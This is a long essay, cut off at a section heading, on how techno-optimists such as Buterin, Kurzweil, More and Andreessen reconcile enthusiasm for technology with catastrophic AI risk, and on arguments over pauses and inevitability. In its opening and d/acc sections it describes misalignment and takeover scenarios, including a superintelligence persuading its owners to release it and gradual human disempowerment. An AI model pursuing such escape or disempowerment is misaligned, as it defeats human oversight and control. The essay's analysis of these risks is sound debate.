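# How techno-optimists have incorporated catastrophic AI risk into their worldview

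## What techno-optimists believe and what catastrophic AI risk means

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and should usually go faster. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an awkward case for this view because many of the people building it say it could kill everyone. In May 2023, the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies continued to develop AI afterward.

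Some techno-optimists dismiss the warning. Others accept it, and a few put the odds of catastrophe at one in ten or higher, yet they oppose most laws that would limit the building of AI. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, considers himself a techno-optimist but finds it hard to accept that someone could see a real chance of human extinction and still oppose limits on what might cause it. When people expect superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking) to be able to destroy the world within three years and still build it at full speed, a natural reaction is to ask whether they are "some kind of death cult", as Buterin (2026) put it in *Contra Scott on SURA*.

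### Three overlapping movements

The best-known statement of techno-optimism is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the web browser company Netscape, published in October 2023. Andreessen (2023) argues that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are levelling off and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can drive growth forever, with free markets to direct it. He applies this to AI without reservation, claiming that slowing AI will cause deaths it could have prevented and that such deaths are "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, first among the names for what he describes as a campaign "against technology and against life".

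Buterin replied a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed about the gains, noting that life expectancy has climbed over the past century despite dips during the world wars and the Spanish flu. But he argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not find the right direction by itself. He drew the disagreement as a cartoon, which he described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. In the accelerationist's version, a bear chases a traveller down a single road towards a bright castle, so the only mistake is to slow down. In Buterin's version, the bear is still there, but the road forks and one branch leads to a dark castle. The traveller has to choose the right branch, but standing still isn't safe either.

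Transhumanism is older and is more about people than economies. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. Around 1990 the philosopher Max More gave the modern movement a programme called extropianism, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the ideas to a wide public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he forecast that human and machine intelligence would merge.

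Transhumanists also did much of the early thinking about how AI could go wrong. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) recalled that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) packaged arguments that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. The book briefly alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and Musk then set about building a superintelligence himself. Bostrom has also written that permanently closing off the radical transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe (quoted in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*). Anyone who believes this has a reason most people would not share to fear a permanent ban.

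Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started on Twitter in May 2022 with an announcement that its author later called a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Forbes* later identified the author, who went by Beff Jezos, as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and has put much of both into AI safety. Verdon recalled in an online conversation that the founders bonded over mocking that movement and "those that seek to control our lives" (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

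Verdon and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, wrote down the reasoning in July 2022. It runs from physics to politics in a few steps, which Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, presents roughly as follows:

- Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture and use up more free energy, a theory taken from the physicist Jeremy England.
- Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and companies and markets do it better still, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
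- Regulators see too little of so complex a system to steer it, and their rules reduce the variety it needs in order to adapt.
- People should therefore leave the system free and help it speed up, following "the will of the universe".

Truthdig objects that England's theory is speculative and that Verdon infers what people ought to do from what the universe does. The second objection is hard to answer. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor declining to treat a woman's cancer because her body would return useful nutrients to the soil. But the claim about regulators does not depend on the physics. Andreessen makes the same point using the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers.

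The difference between e/acc and transhumanism is less clear than e/acc's founders suggest. The *Notes* disclaim any allegiance to biological life, "in contrast to transhumanism", but most transhumanists would happily leave biology behind too. One veteran of the extropian mailing lists, writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, looked for a reason not to call himself an e/acc and found none. The two still differ in aim, since transhumanists want people to live longer and become more than they are, while Verdon wants civilisation to grow, whatever it is made of.

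### Three ways AI could cause a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. People who worry about it usually have in mind one of three ways it could happen.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. It can happen because developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and a system can score well for reasons nobody wanted. The gravest version of this worry comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong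 ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It supports the first claim with the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The third claim is the contentious one. Success at Go is little evidence of how far training misses its target, and a reader can accept the other claims while thinking that developers will get the goals close enough.

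In cases of misuse, the AI does what its user asks, and the user wants to do harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Governments could also misuse AI. Buterin (2025) argued in *d/acc* that militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, since they are willing to do frightening things and safety laws tend to exempt them. He also takes seriously the fear that AI could give a single regime permanent control of the world. Many optimists fear that outcome more than rogue AI, and they suspect that strict control of AI would make it more likely.

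The third route is gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI because it decides faster and better. This can happen without an attack or a malicious actor. Rulers have historically needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people much of their leverage. If machines do all of that work, people lose that leverage, and there may be no single moment at which anyone would have objected. Buterin calls the end state "irreversible human disempowerment". He told 80,000 Hours that the big question is whether AI belongs with the printing press and other tools that people feared and then welcomed, or with the much rarer cases of one species displacing a weaker one.

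Concern about catastrophic AI risk extends beyond the AI companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, answered a 2024 survey, and more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

### The ladder of restriction

Restriction means any binding limit on building or releasing AI. The word covers measures so different that "opposes restriction" means little until one knows which measure. They form a rough ladder, from mildest to strictest:

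1. Liability: somebody has to pay for the damage an AI system does.
2. Mandatory testing: developers must check powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.
3. A short wait: developers hold a finished model back for some weeks or months.
4. A pause: developers stop training stronger models for a fixed period.
5. A ban: nobody may build AI beyond a certain level, with no end date.

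Even the mildest measure, legal liability, leaves room for argument over who should pay. Buterin would hold users liable first, because he thinks this encourages developers to make tools that stay under human control. Since a user may have no money, he would also hold liable the companies that run or develop the models, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks in the course of causing a disaster.

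SB-1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have combined the two lowest rungs by requiring safety testing for models that cost over $100 million to train and making careless developers liable. Buterin did not share the common view that the bill threatened open-source software, but he thought it was too closely tailored to conditions at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the threshold.

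The standard example of the fourth rung is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and over a thousand people initially signed it, including Musk. Buterin proposes a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, but only if liability proved too weak. Yudkowsky has called for a ban. Pacing, a term that came into use in 2026, belongs between the third and fourth rungs because it slows the most advanced development by a limited amount without stopping it.

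Research into making AI safe is not on the ladder, because it does not restrict development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, from the abilities to build new AI safely and to measure its risks. This distinction resolves some apparent contradictions, such as Bayeslord's insistence that e/acc welcomes work on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) as "reliability engineering".

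### Who grants the risk

The table shows where eight prominent figures stand. All of them expect enormous benefits from advanced technology, including Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A dash means the person has not committed to a number.

| Thinker | Grants the risk? | Stated probability | Position on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | – | Accepts giving up specific dangerous designs; rejected the 2023 call for a pause |
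| Max More | Yes, but thinks others exaggerate it | – | Rejects a pause or a ban |
| Vitalik Buterin | Yes | About 10% (2023), 8–9% (2024), 12% (August 2025) | Accepts liability, and a soft pause if liability is not enough |
| Marc Andreessen | **Denies it** | 0% (2024) | Rejects any rung that would slow AI |
| Guillaume Verdon | **Denies it** | "Zero or near zero" (by 2023) | Rejects top-down control in general |
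| Nick Bostrom | Yes | – | Accepts a brief pause just before full deployment; rejects a long one |
| Elon Musk | Yes | 10–20% (2024) | Signed the 2023 call for a pause; backed pacing in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | 25% (September 2025) | Accepts mandatory testing and pacing; rejects a general pause |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which is broader than extinction, and few of the estimates specify a time period. They also change. Buterin lowered his in 2024, partly because the previous year's progress had felt incremental, but that reason had weakened by November 2026, when he was writing about AI proving the Riemann hypothesis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so he distrusts treating it as a fixed probability.

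Verdon's "near zero" estimate of the probability of catastrophe may not cover a future in which AI had replaced humanity. He has said that e/acc wants to minimise existential risk "to life itself, as a whole", and he expects intelligence to move into machines, so he might not count that future as a catastrophe.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a person's whole view of the issue depends on this number. He thought the benefits of going faster clearly outweigh the risk at one in a thousand, that carrying on would be crazy at one in two, and that the answer is unclear between 1% and 10%. The table supports this for the lowest estimates, since the two men who say zero also reject restriction most completely. Higher estimates are a poor guide to which policies a person supports. Musk's estimate is close to Buterin's, but Musk signed a call for an immediate pause,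 while Buterin would begin with liability. Amodei's estimate is the highest in the table, and he opposes a general pause.

So techno-optimists who accept the risk have reasons for their optimism besides the odds of catastrophe, and these come down to five arguments. Those who deny the risk also use some of these arguments, in case they are wrong.

- Somebody will build advanced AI whatever any one country or company decides, which is how transhumanists answered the computer scientist Bill Joy when he proposed giving up dangerous research in 2000.
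- People can build protective technology faster than others build the means of attack, the programme that Buterin calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc.
- Competition among many AI systems and their owners will keep any one of them from taking over.
- People can merge with AI and share in its powers or, in the more radical version, accept it as humanity's successor.
- Delay has victims of its own, because people will die of diseases that a faster AI would have cured.

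## The argument that AI will be built whatever anyone decides

The first full debate over whether people could hold AI back took place in 2000, and techno-optimists still use its arguments. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked the world to give up several kinds of research, including work on intelligent robots. Ray Kurzweil and Max More accepted that the danger was real, but replied that the world would never agree to give up the research and that a partial agreement would be worse than none.

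The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) had already published a shorter version of their reply in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected people to be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed human extinction among the possible results, but he doubted that fear of this would stop anyone. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

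### Joy's call for relinquishment

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine, singled out the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics. Joy dated his worry to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. The products of these technologies could copy themselves, whereas a nuclear bomb goes off once. Making a bomb also takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to make these products, so a small group could release an engineered plague. He also expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and feared that he was helping to build the species that would replace his own. He reported that Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

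Joy rejected two ways out. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and he thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that invented them would arm its enemies. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He wanted a similar system of inspection on a far larger scale, and expected companies and citizens to resent the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

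Joy himself supplied some of his critics' best arguments. He conceded that ideas, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined, and that anyone can copy them once they are out. Joy was most frightened that a few people with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. That possibility also makes a ban hardest to enforce, because inspectors would have to watch a great many people.

### Kurzweil's and More's replies

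Kurzweil set out his case that October. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, began by agreeing with Joy about the danger. He had helped bring it to Joy's attention, and on panels he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics who doubted that the technologies would work at all. He expected routine biotechnology laboratories to be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb before long. But he rejected the remedy, for four reasons:

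1. There is no single project to ban. Nanotechnology is the result of every industry making its products smaller, and "myriad projects with diverse goals" are working towards it.
2. The benefits and the dangers come from the same science. Medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computing, so a ban broad enough to remove the danger would also remove the cures.
3. A broad ban would drive the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. Terrorists and other "less responsible practitioners" would then have the expertise to themselves.
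4. Companies and countries compete with one another, so giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide".

To support the second point, Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had argued that the good parts of modern technology can't be separated from the bad. Kaczynski wanted to get rid of all of it. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad were inseparable but disagreed that the harm outweighed the good.

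The third point is the weakest. Kurzweil assumed that development would continue "unimpeded" underground, but people working in secret can't recruit openly, raise much money or publish. That might not matter to someone growing a virus in a college laboratory, but it matters more for a technology that needs a lot of equipment and many specialists.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the idea that machine intelligence was inevitable. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a published exchange with Kurzweil, he wrote that nobody had any basis for claiming that it would or would not arrive. His objection was reasonable at the time, but it is much weaker now that AI has improved so much. The remaining question is whether people who are able to build such machines could decide not to.

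More had answered Joy sooner, within weeks of the *Wired* essay, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which is the angrier of the two replies. He credited Kurzweil with having already argued that a ban could not work. He put the chances of global relinquishment succeeding at "practically zero", because six billion people would not all agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, health and military strength. Governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no hope that they could control every company and hidden group in the world.

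More then argued that a partly successful effort to stop would be worse than a failed one, because the careful people would keep their promise and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He called this unilateral disarmament and compared Joy to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. The argument is strong against a country or company stopping alone. It does not apply to an agreement that covers everybody, so More also had to claim that no such agreement was possible.

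More's essay also contains early versions of the other four arguments. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, both to build defences and to stay ahead of hostile competitors. He wanted people to absorb machine intelligence into themselves, so that "they become part of us". He also counted the people who would die of ageing and disease during any delay.

He also wrote that relinquishment would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge, even if it did improve humanity's odds of survival, so proof that a ban could work would not have changed his mind. Many later accelerationists have avoided making this admission.

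### What the two optimists conceded

Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level", which he called fine-grained. People would give up specific dangerous designs but not the whole field. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that researchers should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Self-copying machines would instead have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

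He also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. Someone who supported all of this for AI in 2026 would favor fairly strict restrictions and be far from Andreessen's position.

Like Kurzweil, Max More accepted fine-grained relinquishment, provided it was voluntary and safer designs were available. But he pointed out, as Kurzweil had not, that reckless developers would ignore narrow rules just as they would broad ones. He took this as one more reason for open societies to go faster.

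In 2005 Kurzweil and Joy agreed that one piece of knowledge was too dangerous to release, and wrote together in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* argues that if Kurzweil prefers secrecy for viruses, he can hardly trust an open market with AI, which is more dangerous. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a genome is a single document that a few people can keep secret. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, argued that fundamental AI abilities are "very difficult to usefully restrict" because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad.

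Kurzweil's reasons for opposing broader limits have changed over the years. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), he called unfriendly AI the most daunting danger of all, but wrote that stopping the technologies was not feasible without "a totalitarian system". This argument allows that a sufficiently brutal government could stop them, and depends on whether anybody would want to live under one. Many people who doubt that AI is unstoppable would agree that totalitarianism is not an acceptable way to stop it.

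By 2023 Kurzweil was using the old argument against a much smaller proposal, a six-month pause. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) gave two practical reasons for not signing the open letter that called for it. The criterion, systems "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague, and those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. Little of his case from 2000 applies to a six-month pause, except the difficulty of getting competitors to accept it. Research would not go underground for half a year, and a short delay is not economic suicide if competitors pause too.

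Kurzweil has since become more hopeful about that. In 2024 he doubted that countries would observe a ban on autonomous weapons while their enemies ignored it, but he welcomed the European Union's AI Act and a declaration on AI safety by 28 governments. He also recalled that when he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable. It has not happened, which he credits to human wisdom.

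### The Mechanize essay

The belief that superintelligence is inevitable is now common enough to have drawn criticism. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) calls it false and blames it for a lot of bad debate about AI. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, defend the belief in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that physical limits and economic incentives have largely settled which technologies people will develop, in what order and in what form, whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

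Kurzweil argued mostly from incentives. The Mechanize founders add evidence from the history of invention, where different people often arrive at the same thing at almost the same time:

- Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886.
- Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937.
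- Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day.

They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later. They point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies despite having developed separately for over 10,000 years.

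In another case of simultaneous invention, Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley reports that in surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all had two or more independent inventors at about the same time.

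A list of coincidences can't show how common they are, though, and a fuller count gives a much lower figure. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes a study by Hill and Stein of the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit almost every protein structure they work out, usually before publishing it. From these deposits, Hill and Stein could see that separate teams had been working on the same problem for only 2.9% of proteins.

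Both findings can be right. Researchers have thousands of proteins to choose from, so two teams seldom pick the same one, but many inventors could see that a telephone would be valuable. Superintelligence is a bigger prize, so the Mechanize founders are probably right that if one AI company gave up, another would build it soon afterwards.

But simultaneous invention only suggests what happens when one inventor drops out, and a law can apply to all of them at once. Bell and Gray filed at the same patent office, and one American law could have stopped them both. Whittle and von Ohain support the argument better, because they worked in countries that would soon be at war and no government had authority over both. The obstacle to limiting AI is rivalry between governments, and the number of people who have the same idea is weak evidence of whether rival governments can reach a deal.

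The historical record also suggests that technologies can be delayed long after they become feasible. An analysis of major inventions up to 1970, quoted by (Roughly) Daily, compared when each one appeared with when it first became feasible. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of becoming feasible, and the rest took between ten and fifty years. People notice opportunities faster than they used to, but even in the twentieth century a feasible invention could take decades to appear, including when nobody was trying to hold it back.

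### How the claim narrows

The most detailed reply to Mechanize came three weeks later from Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) points out that the essay narrows its claim partway through. It opens by claiming that the entire course of technology is fixed in advance. The founders then explain that countries have been able to restrict nuclear power because it has substitutes, and human cloning because it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. By the end, they claim only that people cannot forgo a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

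Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always decide afterwards that a technology people gave up was never decisive. That is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues offer two tests that anyone can apply beforehand, namely whether a technology has a substitute and how soon it brings benefits. AI passes both more clearly than almost anything else, because in principle it can do any task a person can. The narrower claim is serious, but in the same passage the founders concede that delaying or regulating such a technology "may be possible".

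Drago has better evidence against the idea that technologies must arrive in a fixed order and form. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

His most telling example is AI itself. Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check the size of the effect, and other people might have made similar choices a few years later. Even then, the delay would have been as long as the one advocates of a pause are asking for.

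The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something that will happen anyway. The founders do have an answer, which is that the one real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about. But if a small company can hasten automation by hiring engineers, it is hard to see why a large government could not delay it.

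### Three claims that run together

"AI is inevitable" can mean at least three things, and each would rule out different measures.

| Claim | What it would rule out, if true | Where its advocates stand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop AI for ever | A ban meant to be permanent | Vinge, More and Barnett and colleagues hold it; Kurzweil holds it for any society short of a totalitarian one |
| Nobody can delay AI by years | A long pause as well | Kurzweil doubts that rivals would stop together; Barnett and colleagues allow that delay may be possible |
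| Nobody's choices affect what kind of AI people build | Even testing and liability, as ways of making AI safer | Barnett and colleagues hold it "to a first approximation"; Vinge, Kurzweil and More reject it |

The claim that AI cannot be stopped for ever is the easiest to believe. A permanent ban would have to hold in every country, under every future government, while the knowledge spread and computers became cheaper. DeepSeek's $6 million model suggests how quickly the cost of catching up can fall.

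Even if AI is certain to be built eventually, people who take the danger seriously still have a reason to delay it if, say, ten more years would give researchers time to make it safer. Transhumanists should find this easy to accept, since they have never treated the certainty of death as a reason to give up on medicine.

An optimist who opposes a pause because AI is inevitable, then, also has to show that delay is impossible, and the case for that is much weaker. It depends on whether rival companies and governments can agree to slow down and then check on each other, and past attempts at restraint are far better evidence on that question than the history of the telephone. Joy called verification a difficult problem but "not an unsolvable one", and he thought the difficulty would lie in telling forbidden work from legitimate commercial work. With AI, inspectors could at least look for computers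 and specialists, which are easier to count than ideas. The strongest models need huge amounts of computing power, as the Mechanize founders' own estimate for GPT-4 implies, and Drago adds that so few people can advance the field that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars.

The most sweeping claim is that no choice affects the kind of AI people build, and it doesn't fit with the rest of the optimists' case. If it didn't matter who built AI, More would have had no reason to fear that restraint would leave it to the hateful and the authoritarian. Kurzweil's safety guidelines would be pointless if nobody could influence the design. Even Vinge, who was sure that superhuman intelligence was coming, thought people had the "freedom to establish initial conditions" and could make its arrival less harmful. He compared this to starting an avalanche, which takes only a small nudge, but admitted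 that people might not know which nudge was the right one.

Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders, has also written about delay as something people could choose. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says he would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He opposes slowing down because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. In a 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he doubted that any single AI would ever be powerful enough to take over the world by surprise, though he also wrote that he would probably refuse a cure for ageing if it raised the probability of extinction by 40 percentage points. His position depends on his estimates of the benefits and risks, so someone who thought the risk was high could accept his reasoning and favour a pause.

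Techno-optimists who want to steer AI have to disagree with Mechanize about whether the order in which technologies arrive is fixed. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computer systems must come before tools for defending them. Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration depends on the same belief, since nobody can put protective technology first if the order is already fixed.

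## Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Buterin's proposal for deliberately choosing the order in which technologies are developed. He wants those that protect people and spread power to come before those that attack people or concentrate power. He introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. A second essay, in January 2025, addressed what to do if dangerous AI arrives before the defences are ready, a gap critics had found in the first.

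### Why AI worries an optimist

Much of Buterin's case for technology in general resembles Andreessen's. In 2023 Buterin called the costs of even a decade of delay "incredibly high". He wrote that a world with chips in almost everything would have seemed utopian in 1945, when a computer filled a room, just as an end to ageing and disease may seem utopian now. He also distrusted calls for restraint because of their history. In the 1970s, the fear that a growing population would use up the Earth's resources helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India.

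Buterin made an exception for AI. Two days later, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) quoted the relevant passages at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Buterin described AI as "a new type of mind" that might overtake human abilities and become the planet's dominant species. He wrote that it could also kill everyone and that, unlike the world wars and the Spanish flu, extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild. He admitted that this was speculative and that people should be wary of stories with many steps.

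But Buterin thought that even the survivors of a peaceful transition might lose control. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child and whether they could eventually persuade the child to sign a paper freeing them. He thought they could, and that a superintelligence could do the same to its owners. Nielsen found this plausible but pointed out that chess computers far outplay people and show no sign of taking over the world championship. That is only mildly reassuring, because chess programs haven't been given control of anything outside chess.

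Buterin was just as worried about people who control AI. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he feared that the same kind of technology would let 500 people rule a country. He also feared that a dictator with an army of robots could invade a neighbour within an hour of losing his temper on social media. So he needed a remedy for dangerous AI that did not give a few people control of it.

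### Why easy defence favours free societies

D/acc centres on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to protect. Buterin thinks this balance affects both how many people die and what kind of government the survivors get.

When attack is easy, nobody is safe on their own, so people arm themselves or look for a protector. A protector strong enough to keep everyone else out is also strong enough to stay in power permanently. In the 2025 essay, Buterin expects such a world to go through a period of "war of all against all", followed by rule by the strongest. Easy defence lets a small community refuse a larger neighbour's demands without joining an empire, so people with different ideas about how to live can leave one another alone.

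His favourite example is Switzerland, which has mountains to keep invaders out and has traded freely with its neighbours. He has also contrasted trading islands, which he thinks tend towards openness and democracy, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. A few countries are weak evidence for a law of history, and one of Buterin's own examples complicates the law he proposes. Castles are excellent for defence, but they helped to produce feudal lords, because only lords could afford them. He says that he wants defence like Switzerland's, not medieval feudalism's, which means that defensive technology protects freedom only if ordinary people can have it too.

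Buterin also prefers defence because of what he learned from a funding experiment on Ethereum. Some recipients of community grants had annoyed people, so he proposed letting anyone pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding. "Lots of people hated it," he reported. He concluded that groups are much worse at deciding together what to punish than what to reward, and often end up leaving punishment to a central board. If people can protect themselves, they have fewer decisions about punishment to make together.

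### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts protective technology into four domains. A technology from each shows how varied the programme is:

- **Physical:** solar panels and batteries let a town keep its lights on after an attack on the national grid.
- **Biological:** air filters and cheap virus detectors slow a pandemic, whether it began in nature or in a laboratory.
- **Cyber:** formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a program does exactly what its designers specified, which removes many of the errors that hackers exploit.
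- **Information:** Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and publishes a correction only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful.

In the 2025 essay, Buterin imagines how the biological defences would work together in 2042. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases of a new virus in one city at 60%. Within a day after the virus is sequenced, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine will follow within weeks. Filters have already cut transmission. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected, which is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case on average. The outbreak ends in two months with no lockdown.

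Buterin believes that defensive work often brings other benefits. For example, research into viruses that linger in the body after Covid might help to explain Alzheimer's disease. If so, techno-optimists could build defences without giving up much of the progress they want.

Deciding what counts as defensive is harder than the list suggests. Buterin acknowledged that some cases fit imperfectly, and classed nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral. Nielsen replied that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that a country could let its enemies die by withholding a vaccine, though this does not make the vaccine a weapon. Most technologies, including AI, can be used for both attack and defence. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers is an empirical question.

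### What goes wrong without each part

The programme's full name in 2025 was "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". Buterin defended this long name by describing what happens to people who drop part of it.

Supporters of e/acc roughly want decentralised acceleration without much concern for defence. Buterin grants that this may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group one fears. But he argues that if attacks stay easy, the world remains at constant risk of a catastrophe or of a strongman who promises to prevent one. Decentralised acceleration also does nothing to stop AI systems from displacing people in general.

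Others would accept central control for the sake of defence. At the extreme, Bostrom has imagined a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to inspect. Buterin objects that the authorities are often the source of the danger. He points out that governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spread through the air. Whether the research started the pandemic is still disputed, but the WHO's delay is enough to support his point that a central authority's mistakes affect everyone.

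His followers on social media seemed to share this distrust. In nine polls, he asked whether they would rather give one organisation a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or delay AI by ten years for everyone. A majority preferred delay every time, by at least two to one in seven polls. Nielsen pointed out that people who follow the creator of Ethereum are unusually likely to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion. They do suggest that most of Buterin's supporters would accept a delay he considers extremely harmful to avoid a monopoly.

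Finally, some people want decentralised defence without acceleration. Buterin thinks they underrate what growth has done for humanity. He also argues that, short of totalitarian rule, a world that stands still is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. This is a milder version of More's argument from 2000. Buterin accepts that slowing down has worked in some cases, such as the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and says only that it cannot work for ever.

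### Bostrom's earlier version

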